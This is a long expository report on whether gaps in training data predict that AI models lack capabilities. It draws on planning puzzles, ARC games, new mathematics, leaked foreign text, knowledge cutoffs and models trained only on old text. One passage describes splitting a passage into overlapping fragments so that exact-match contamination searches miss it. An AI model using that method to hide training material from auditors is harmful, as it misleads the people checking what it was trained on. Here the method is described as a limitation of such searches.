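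Theory makes the explanation plausible. The generator's training data surely included full glasses of water and half-full glasses of wine. But if wine nearly always appears at one level, a model may learn that level as part of a wine glass's appearance, as with the purple kettles.

In March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built into its GPT-4o model, and users soon got pictures of full wine glasses from it. The old generator, DALL-E 3, was a separate diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. OpenAI described the new generator as autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. The new generator also follows detailed instructions better. The new design could explain the full glasses even if the training pictures were the same.

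More or better training pictures could also explain the new generator's full glasses. OpenAI has published neither system's training images, and nobody outside the company is known to have checked them. The full glass had become a popular test by the time the new generator came out, so a believer in the original explanation can reply that OpenAI may have added the missing pictures, though it may equally have added none.

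The full wine glass case counts as untested, although people often cite it as a refutation. DALL-E 3 failed to draw full glasses and GPT-4o succeeded, but either model may have had pictures of them in its training data. A better test would compare two copies of one image generator, one trained with pictures of full wine glasses and one without.

### Planning puzzles under false names

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, designed a test that doesn't require access to a model's training data. In *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?* (2023), he argued that language models retrieve something close to a plan in their training data rather than planning in the usual sense. If he was right, rewording a planning problem so that it no longer resembles anything in that data should make it much harder for a model, even if the problem's logic stays the same.

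His group used Blocksworld, a classic problem in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. In the disguised version, called Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block became "attack" and putting it down became "succumb". The prompt still specified exactly when each action was possible and what it changed. Renaming the actions doesn't affect ordinary planning software. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 one worked example, and it solved about 34% of the ordinary problems but only about 4% of the disguised ones.

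OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview, released in September 2024, to reason at length before answering. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The group had already published the disguised problems, so the model might have trained on them. But in another version, where random strings of characters replaced the names, it still solved about 37%, while GPT-4 had solved almost none.

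Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer models on a wider range of planning problems. GPT-5 solved about as many of the undisguised problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names in the problems still hurt every language model's performance, though less than earlier studies had found. Kambhampati was therefore right that familiar wording matters, but wrong to treat it as a requirement.

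Kambhampati calls o1 and its successors large reasoning models to distinguish them from ordinary language models. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (2025), he and two colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning gradually builds an answer-checker's judgements into the model, so that the model can later retrieve what it once had to search for. This would explain some of the improvement, but it would also mean that the missing material was supplied after pretraining, at a stage where outsiders have even less chance of checking for it.

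The prediction came true for GPT-4 under the prompts that the group tried. As a claim about language models in general, it is rated a false inference, because later models could often plan with those particular random strings even though their training data is very unlikely to have included such plans. If this is retrieval, the models must be retrieving methods, which can apply to problems that the data never contained.

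By 2026, models taking the more demanding tests were no longer told the rules. They had to discover what their actions did before they could plan, as in the latest version of François Chollet's puzzles.

### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry, and the ones used for scoring are kept off the public web. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet said he thought language models did badly because they relied mostly on memory, and even memorising the whole internet wouldn't help when every puzzle was new.

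The evidence at that point supported Chollet. GPT-4o, released the month before, scored about 5%. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. Chollet accepted the result as genuine and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He also argued that o3 was a different kind of system from earlier language models, and that GPT-4 would not have reached the same score with more computation.

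Critics pointed out that OpenAI had included 75% of ARC's public training puzzles in o3's training data. Chollet had published them so that systems could learn the format and basic ideas. They don't contain the answers to the hidden puzzles, but they make those puzzles less novel. Someone who has practised on 300 puzzles by the same designer will have a good idea of the kinds of rule to expect.

The same problem came up with later models. In its analysis of the 2025 competition, the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colours when reasoning about a puzzle, even though the prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. Knowing the format doesn't mean it had seen the answers, but it does mean that a high score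 on hidden grid puzzles no longer measured how a model copes with something wholly unfamiliar.

ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, replaces the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a top score of 99.9% on games that are not public. The foundation had set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among the players who completed each level. At its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

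Astra's scores on the games depended heavily on how the testers connected it to them. In the standard set-up, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. In the other, which preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long conversations, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting. Its training data was the same in both, so a gap in that data can't explain the difference. Someone who saw only its worst score in the standard set-up, 17.5%, might well have concluded that it couldn't play unfamiliar games.

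ARC Prize admits it was wrong to predict, before launching the games, that AI would need many more actions than people even when it won. Once a frontier model had worked out how a game functioned, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize also notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world, and it does not regard Astra as artificial general intelligence.

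ARC Prize's post leaves open whether OpenAI trained Astra on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Even if it did, Astra had to discover the rules of the hidden games by playing them. Chollet's prediction that language models would fail on puzzles missing from their data therefore counts as a false inference. His other idea, that earlier models relied mainly on memory, may still be correct, since GPT-4o did very badly on puzzles that o3 could solve.

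### New mathematics

A training set can't contain a proof that nobody has found, so open problems in mathematics should be an ideal test of what a model can do beyond its data. However, it is hard to be sure that a problem is really open.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. These problems are among the more than a thousand questions left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025) that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website that collects the problems, called the announcement a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions that other mathematicians had already published. Weil deleted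 his post.

GPT-5's successful literature search doesn't show whether it could have proved the results itself, though critics of AI took this as a sign that models can only find what people have already written. The error came from a supporter of AI, who wrongly assumed that a solution was missing from the literature.

That same month, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argued on a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that language models work within the patterns of their training data. He said that a model trained on physics from before 1915 would never have come up with general relativity, and that new science and mathematics would require a system to go beyond what it had learned.

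Better examples than Weil's appeared within months. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof of Erdős problem 728. The mathematician Terence Tao described it as more or less the work of AI alone. People who searched the literature found similar results with similar methods, but not this one. This is consistent with a model combining familiar parts, and shows that the combination can be new.

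Results later in the year were far larger. In *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had posted hundreds of papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A computer check establishes that a proof is correct, but not that it is new.

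Some of the results are very unlikely to have already been in the literature. One was a way to multiply very large numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the number of digits. The mathematician David Harvey noted in October 2026 that most researchers had thought n log n was the best possible. Another was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, made with AI in November 2026. Mathematicians would almost certainly have known about an earlier published proof.

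Misra's claim counts as a false inference for mathematics, because models produced proofs that were missing from their training data. A defender could still answer that even a hard proof follows from axioms and methods the model has learned, whereas Einstein changed the starting assumptions. This distinction is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that new mathematics is out of reach. The proofs don't test the part of the claim about relativity, because the models that produced them had learned physics from after 1915.

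### A finding that looked like CRISPR

People can also argue that a model is original because what it produced was absent from its training data. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. The system resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes, but nobody yet knew what it did.

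Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the CRISPR-like discovery attributed to Claude was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared this work with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Anthropic responded that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

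If Anthropic is right, the Copenhagen work did not reach the agents through training on those conversations or through colleagues who had read them. That would make copying less likely, but it wouldn't show how much of the discovery was Claude's own. Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Such guidance would reach the agents in context, whatever their training data contained. Two groups searching DNA databases for systems like CRISPR can also find the same thing independently.

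The dispute is not scored because nobody argued that Claude lacked a capability. Settling it would require the instructions and intermediate results from the 21-hour search, which would show who or what pointed the agents towards the enzymes.

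## Searching training sets for what was said to be missing

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its image generators trained on pictures of full wine glasses. Some language models are easier to check because their developers searched the training data or published it. Searches of this data have found a lot of material that people believed was missing, especially text in foreign languages, and have also confirmed a few real gaps.

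### French in an English training set

OpenAI tried to train GPT-2 only on English. Its researchers gathered about 8 million web pages, or 40 gigabytes of text, by following links that Reddit users had rated well, and they removed the pages that weren't in English. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues write that they were surprised GPT-2 could still translate a little French. They ran a language detector over the remaining text and found about 10 megabytes of French, roughly one byte in 4,000. Earlier projects on translation without matched sentence pairs had typically used about 500 times as much French.

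The researchers had removed only whole pages, so French quotations in English pages remained. One article quotes a Canadian politician's deleted post in French and then translates it. In another, a man who dislikes the word "perfume" says the French "parfum" is somewhat better. GPT-2's training data therefore contained some French and examples of translation.

GPT-2 translated badly, as measured by BLEU, the usual 0-to-100 score for how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. Given a few example pairs in the prompt, it scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. It scored 11.5 from French into English, when the best system trained without matched sentences scored 33.5. The difference makes sense, because translating into English requires recognising French but not writing it.

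The supposed lack of French in GPT-2's training data counts as a false premise, though a mild one, because its developers only reported a surprising result and did not ask anyone to rely on the gap. OpenAI's public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes GPT-2 as learning tasks such as translation from raw text with "no task-specific training data". This is true in that nobody gave it a set of translations to learn from, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the data contained no translations.

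Other researchers had made a stronger claim, that models trained only on English could handle languages they had never seen. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language detector line by line over six collections of supposedly English text and found other languages in all of them. A public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data held about 2.5 million tokens of French, roughly in line with OpenAI's 10 megabytes. The developers of C4, the largest collection, had used a classifier to keep only English. It worked well by most standards, but the 0.2% or so of C4 that was foreign still came to an estimated 406 million tokens.

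The leaked text seems to have affected how well the models handled other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested whether a simple program could use a model's internal representations to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. The English model RoBERTa had trained on about 38 million tokens of German and 7,000 of Basque. Using the smaller version of RoBERTa, the program labelled 91% of German words correctly, compared with 82% for a baseline that gives each word its most common label. In Basque it labelled 73% correctly, below the baseline's 78%. Across all the languages they tested, RoBERTa's results correlated more strongly with the amount of training text in each language than with the language's similarity to English.

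This is a correlation, and the amounts are estimates. When the researchers read a sample of lines that the detector had marked as foreign, about a quarter of those from one collection of stories were in English. A stronger test would retrain the models on text known to be purely English, but Blevins and Zettlemoyer doubt that anyone could collect enough of it.

### Thirty million translations

A year later, Google researchers came close to running that test. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) studied PaLM, a Google language model that translated well although its developers had not deliberately given it any translations to learn from.

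They first used a language detector to label each word in the training data and pick out documents that mixed English with one of 44 other languages. A second program then turned every sentence in those documents into a list of numbers representing its meaning and looked for close matches, since a sentence and its translation get similar lists. It found more than 30 million translation pairs, with at least thousands for every language and more than a million for the most common ones. Only 0.34% of the training documents or fragments contained such a pair.

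These figures are a lower limit. The search covered only language pairs that included English, and it couldn't detect translations shorter than a sentence, so it would have missed the example of the man who preferred "parfum".

Retraining PaLM without the translations would have cost too much, so Briakou and colleagues trained small versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They removed one kind of text at a time and replaced it with other text to keep the total amount the same. The table gives average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt.

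| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any text mixing English and another language | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only, as far as the tools could tell | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing the translations lowered the smaller model's score by more than half but the larger model's by less than two points. With five examples in the prompt, the removal lowered the larger model's score by three points. The larger model could apparently learn to translate from much weaker evidence, such as separate French and English documents. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models were tiny by current standards. But the result suggests that missing examples of a task are weaker evidence of inability in a larger model.

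The larger model's score of 17.3 after training on almost nothing but English is harder to interpret. The language detector made some mistakes, so a little foreign text remained in the training data. The model could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet, which it may have partly understood through words they share with English. Writing in other languages suffered much more. The model could mostly manage without having seen translations, but not after seeing almost no text in a language such as Russian. On chrF, which compares short runs of characters, its score for translating English into a middle group of languages that included Russian, Chinese and Arabic fell from 26.5 to 4.9, even with five examples in the prompt.

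The search also showed how to get better translations from the full PaLM. Translations in the training data often followed a label in the target language, such as "Français:", whereas researchers normally prompted models with "French:". With no examples in the prompt, switching to the native label raised PaLM's average chrF score for translating out of English from 31 to 45, mostly because PaLM answered in the right language more often. Anyone who had tried only the usual prompt would have underestimated PaLM and might have blamed its training data.

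PaLM's translations don't count as a case, because nobody had argued that it would be unable to translate. People had instead taken its ability as a sign of how far models can go beyond their data. Assuming that training data is missing can therefore make a model look better at generalising than it is.

### Seventeen sums out of two thousand

GPT-3's developers searched its training data to check whether it had merely memorised arithmetic. They looked for each of the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus", and found 17. A similar search for 2,000 subtractions found two. GPT-3 got 94% of the subtractions right, compared with about 80% of the additions.

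The search would have missed a sum laid out in a column, worked through in words or included in a shop's accounts. But GPT-3 answered about 1,600 additions correctly, so memorisation could explain its score only if the search had missed more than 90 sums for each one it found. GPT-3's mistakes also looked like failed calculation, since it often failed to carry a one. It is therefore very likely that most of the sums were missing from the training data and that GPT-3 calculated the answers. This strengthens the case against Bender and Koller's prediction about addition, because GPT-3's score is hard to dismiss as memorisation.

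In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) objected that searching for whole sums is too narrow. They counted how often each number appeared in the training data that the research group EleutherAI had published for its models. They then asked the largest of these models, GPT-J, to multiply and add small numbers, and compared its accuracy on the most common tenth of the numbers with its accuracy on the least common tenth.

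With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right on average, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most common numbers than for the least common. It did over 20 points better when multiplying by 24 than by 23. For addition, it averaged 88%, with a gap of 17 points. The gaps grew to 90 points for multiplication and 22 for addition when the researchers instead counted how often a number appeared within five words of the correct answer. A model that had properly learned to multiply should do equally well on common and rare numbers, so GPT-J was probably relying partly on remembered combinations.

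Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency caused the difference. Round numbers like 10 and 20 are both common and easy to multiply, which could explain part of the difference. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times, so the study didn't test numbers that were missing from the training data. And the effect disappeared in the easiest task, converting decades into years. After eight examples, GPT-J was right 99.6% of the time, whichever numbers it was given, presumably because it had learned to add a zero.

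The search of GPT-3's training data and the frequency study are compatible. GPT-3 could add numbers whose sum it had very probably never seen, while a smaller model multiplied common numbers much better than less common ones. Together, these results suggest that less data usually means worse performance, but not that a model can do only what its data contains.

### Rare things in pictures

Frequency also matters for models that link pictures with words. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares how often a concept appears in a model's training data with how well the model recognises it. "Zero-shot" performance is how well a model does on a task it wasn't specifically trained for. Accuracy rose by the same amount each time the number of examples was multiplied by the same factor. For example, if going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a bird added ten percentage points, adding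 another ten would take a total of 10,000 pictures. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 would add only about three.

The main analysis leaves out concepts that the search didn't find at all. A supplementary analysis includes them, and the models did significantly worse on them, on average, than on concepts that appeared in the data. This is some of the most direct evidence that missing data predicts poor performance. But a model can still recognise some of these concepts well despite the low average, and a count of zero means only that the search found no match. The result suggests that a model will probably struggle with a bird missing from its training data, but it doesn't prove that the model can't recognise it.

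### Knowledge cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, creates a natural experiment. A researcher can ask the model the same kind of question about dates before and after the cutoff, and the training data should not contain the answers for the later dates.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a training cutoff of October 2023, for economic figures and share prices from January 1990 to February 2025. They also showed it front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and asked for the date.

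| What GPT-4o had to give | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Daily close of the S&P 500 share index, average error | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| The same, with the two previous closes in the prompt | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Whether the index rose or fell, judged from those answers | 81% right | 54% right |
| Exact date of the headlines | 47% right | 8% right |

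The drop in the second row is what the argument from missing data predicts. A share index on a given day is close to an arbitrary fact, and GPT-4o could not recall it for days after the cutoff. The third row shows that a test can easily hide this. With the two previous closes in the prompt, GPT-4o seemed almost as accurate after the cutoff as before it. But the index usually moves by less than 1% a day, so repeating the previous day's figure would give a similar result. GPT-4o's guesses about the direction of the move were little better than chance. Unemployment also changes slowly, which explains why the error in the first row stayed small.

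GPT-4o dated 8% of the later headlines exactly, though Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe its dating of them as essentially random because it was wrong by more than a year on average. Picking a day at random from the period of about 517 days that those headlines came from would be right about 0.2% of the time. GPT-4o may have worked out some of the exact dates from headlines about elections or other scheduled events. Or some later text may have leaked into its training data, in which case the cutoff is less sharp than its official date suggests.

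Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't have the same effect as a real gap in its training data. The researchers told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether the economy had grown faster than 2.5% in particular quarters. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for those after. For quarters after its real training cutoff, its accuracy was only 40%, although there were only six to test.

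Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend testing a model's forecasts only on events after its training cutoff, because it can't have memorised those. This report counts that claim as upheld for the economic figures, since no prompt is likely to make a model recall a closing price it never saw, though a search tool could supply the price in context.

The reverse inference, that a model can recall whatever its training data contained, is also unreliable. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for American economic statistics going back to the Second World War. It recalled unemployment and inflation closely but missed many short-term swings in economic growth, although its training data had presumably included those figures many times. One problem was that statistical agencies revise growth figures after first publishing them, and the model seemed to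 blend the early and revised versions. When the researchers asked for figures up to 2027, past its 2024 cutoff, it supplied forecasts.

A training cutoff only a year or two in the past leaves few later events to test a model on, so some researchers train models only on text from before a chosen date, sometimes many decades ago.

### How a search works, and what it misses

To search for exact text, a program divides the training data into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and stores them in an index. It then divides the text in question the same way and looks up each run. Radford and colleagues did this for GPT-2, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Their index, a Bloom filter, never misses a stored run, but to save memory it allows false matches at a rate of at most one in 100 million.

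Training data can contain text from a test question without giving away the answer. In a common-sense reasoning test of 273 questions, ten contained an eight-word sequence that also appeared in GPT-2's training data. Two of these matches were spurious, and only one of the other eight questions appeared in a passage that gave away the answer.

The bigger problem is that an exact search misses the same information in other forms. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the data reveals when a bridge in an invented town opened, and searches for "The Varnow bridge opened to traffic in May 1931". The search will miss a page that says cars have crossed at Varnow since May 1931. It will also miss a German page or a scanned postcard that gives the date. And it will miss two pages that together reveal the date, one saying that the bridge opened on the same day as the town's school and the other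 that the school opened in May 1931.

Shorter runs catch more of these but also produce more false alarms, since thousands of unrelated pages contain a phrase like "opened to traffic in". Developers have therefore chosen different lengths when checking whether test material was in the training data. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4, while Meta used eight tokens for Llama 3. The same sentence can therefore count as missing under one standard and present under another.

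Liu and colleagues, whose models could complete passages after every exact copy had been deleted, showed that someone could exploit this deliberately. For six passages, they built fine-tuning data that shared no run of text long enough for an exact search to detect. One method was to cut a passage into short, overlapping pieces. A model trained on the pieces could join them and complete the original word for word. An exact search would miss the passage, even though the pieces were made from the whole text and together held all of its information. A claim that a model lacked a capability would rest on a false premise if it relied on such a search.

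The same thing can happen by accident. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the deletion procedure with OLMo-2-1B, a small language model with public training data. Many of the passages the model could reproduce verbatim were software licences and other standard text. Programmers often copy a licence and change only the year or the name, so deleting every exact copy of one version can leave thousands of near-copies.

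Other search methods avoid some of these blind spots but have their own. Fuzzy matching finds near-copies by measuring how many short sequences two texts share, so it can miss a good paraphrase, which may share very few. Comparing sentences by meaning, as Briakou and colleagues did, can find paraphrases and translations, but someone has to decide how similar two sentences must be to count as a match. Language detectors make mistakes with short or unusual lines. None of these methods would find a fact that has to be pieced together from several pages.

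Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, places, dates and numbers in transcripts of companies' calls with investors about their results. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. A search for "Apple" would have found nothing in the masked transcripts. The filters that developers use to remove hazardous material can fail in similar ways.

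A successful search is therefore much stronger evidence than an unsuccessful one. Finding 30 million translations in PaLM's data proves that it contained translations, while a search that finds no match shows only that the data lacks the material in forms the search could recognise.

### Which models outsiders can search

Most of these searches required access to the training data, which few developers provide. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models, including the one used in *Train Once, Answer All*. EleutherAI did the same for GPT-J, but that model dates from 2021. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training data of their leading models. Companies that release a model's parameters often don't release the text it learned from.

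For these models, outsiders have to infer what was in the training data from what the model can reproduce. If a model can complete a long, unpredictable passage word for word, that passage or a close variant was almost certainly in the data. More sophisticated methods try to detect training texts that a model can't reproduce, but Liu and colleagues cite several studies that found flawed tests had made these methods look better than they were.

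A model's failure to recall something is weak evidence that it was missing from the training data, because the model might recall it with a different prompt. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for Apple's month-end share prices from before the model's training cutoff, its answers gave the right direction of change 73% of the time. That rose to 84% when the prompt included the two previous months' prices.

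## Experiments with models trained on data with a known gap

Researchers who assemble the training data themselves can leave something out on purpose, train a model on the rest and test what it can do. They don't have to guess what a company's data contained, although leaving something out completely has proved hard. Most of these experiments don't count as cases, but this report still scores each one as if someone had cited the gap as proof that the model lacked the capability.

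### Models trained only on old text

Training a model only on text from before a certain date leaves a very large gap in its data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, a language model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court rulings. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. GPT-1900, by an independent developer, is smaller still, and its training data is meant to stop at 1900.

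Telling a modern model to write as if it were 1913 doesn't work well, though it would be much cheaper than training a model only on old text. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914, with up to 20 examples of period prose in the prompt. A program trained to date texts placed most of the results in the twenty-first century, but it placed the output of a tiny model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 in the right period.

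Modern text gets into old collections when libraries stamp and catalogue books, later editors add introductions and footnotes, or catalogues give the wrong date. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier model of nineteenth-century London that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to detect documents containing words and phrases too modern for their supposed date, and removed those documents, but the classifier missed some. A version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter model could give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

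For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues wrote rules to delete library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes. They then tested the model, along with Talkie and GPT-1900, on historical events from Wikipedia's timelines. One test measured the probability each model assigned to descriptions of the events. This probability fell for events from around each model's cutoff onward, but Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on modern text, showed no such fall. The other test asked the models about 1,744 events. Another AI model marked the answers either strictly, requiring the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, or loosely, requiring only the detail.

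| Model | Before cutoff, strict | After cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, loose | After cutoff, loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talkie-1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 0.1% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Talkie got none of the 1,025 events after 1930 right by the strict standard. It would have got about 350 right if it had learned as much about those years as about the years before. The claim that these models can't recall later history therefore holds, as theory predicts for arbitrary facts.

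The test is much worse at finding small leaks. TypewriterLM failed on nearly 94% of the events from its own period, so its failure on a later event is hardly evidence that the event was missing from its data. Luo and colleagues found two leaks by tracing suspicious answers to particular books. TypewriterLM's output correctly gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, and an earlier version could describe the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The sources were probably later volumes of *Mineral Resources of the United States* and the journal of the House of Representatives. The catalogue dated every volume to the year its series began, 1882 and 1789 respectively, so the date filter let them all through.

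Later training can also introduce the kind of material that the original data lacked. To turn Talkie into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues wrote training examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had Anthropic's Claude rate its answers. An earlier version of Talkie talked in listicles after this stage. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed each training answer to use only words from a particular old passage, plus common words such as "the". GPT-1900's developer used answers that modern models had written without that restriction.

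A model's output doesn't necessarily reveal a gap in its training data. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), a model of Classical Chinese used flawless grammar to explain Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade from the Zhou dynasty and the internet in terms of Qing manufacturing quotas.

### How much the missing century costs

To see what else Talkie lacked, Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but trained on text from today's web. The twin did better on average, but the two were close on basic language understanding and arithmetic. About half of the difference on knowledge tests disappeared when the researchers dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

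Some of the remaining difference comes from errors in the text of the old books, which software had transcribed from scans. In controlled experiments, a model learned only 30% as efficiently from such text as from a human transcription, though simple cleaning raised that to about 70%. This makes it hard to attribute Talkie's weaknesses to its missing century, because the twin's data differed in quality as well as in date.

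The wording of a test also affects scores. Luo and colleagues rewrote the scenes in a standard test, which asks a model to pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, in old-fashioned prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that Talkie scored 44% and its twin 34% on questions of knowledge and inference taken from texts of 1831 to 1930. A tester who used only modern questions would have blamed missing knowledge for failures partly caused by unfamiliar English.

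### Python without computers

Talkie's training data stops before the first electronic computers, so it should contain no programming. Levine and colleagues tested whether Talkie and smaller models like it could learn Python from a few examples in the prompt. Each model had 100 tries at each problem in a standard set and passed a problem if at least one try worked.

The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with size. All their correct programs were either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting success, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by copying that function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

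Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that makes many small edits to an example will sometimes make the right one by chance, especially in 100 tries. In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) thinks a clever person from the 1930s could easily learn Python, and that Talkie's results show the model can't, "not really".

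Examples in a prompt are a fairly weak form of elicitation, and fine-tuning got more out of the model. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the Hugging Face user ricdomolm reports fine-tuning Talkie on 100,000 step-by-step records of software agents at work. Over five runs, the fine-tuned model solved an average of 20 of 446 real problems from Python projects, or 4.5%. The modern twin, after the same fine-tuning, solved about 26, or 5.8%. That difference is small enough to be partly chance.

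The claim that a model trained on pre-1931 text can't write Python therefore counts as a false inference, but only barely, because the 100,000 records supplied much of what was missing. Talkie did not learn to write Python from patents and newspapers alone. The near-tie also doesn't prove that the missing computer text was unimportant, since both models failed almost every time and the test could therefore show little difference between them.

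### Leading GPT-1900 to later physics

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Misra predicted that a model trained on the physics of that time never would. Testing a modern model can't settle the question, because its training data already includes general relativity.

In an experiment reported in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model from OpenAI three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. They asked it which of two rival ideas in each episode was a reinterpretation of the evidence. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names, but only about half the time, no better than guessing, when the names were replaced. The exception was Einstein against Lorentz, where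 it was right in every trial, with or without the real names. It may have recognized the episode despite the changed names or judged the ideas on their merits, and twelve trials per condition are too few to tell which.

GPT-1900 avoids the problem, at least in principle. Its developer continued pretraining it on physics texts, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, such as radioactive decay and the way light knocks electrons out of metal. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports that the model scored 0.58 on the developer's own physics test and that a later version did better.

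That number may overstate what the model could work out on its own. The model seems to have started from the standard GPT-1900, whose training data includes some text from after 1900, according to its developer, mhla, in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. A second version supposedly has no such text. The prompts also pointed the model to the observations that turned out to matter, which physicists in 1900 had to pick out for themselves. Rewarding better answers can also teach the model later physics if whoever designed the reward knows the right answers.

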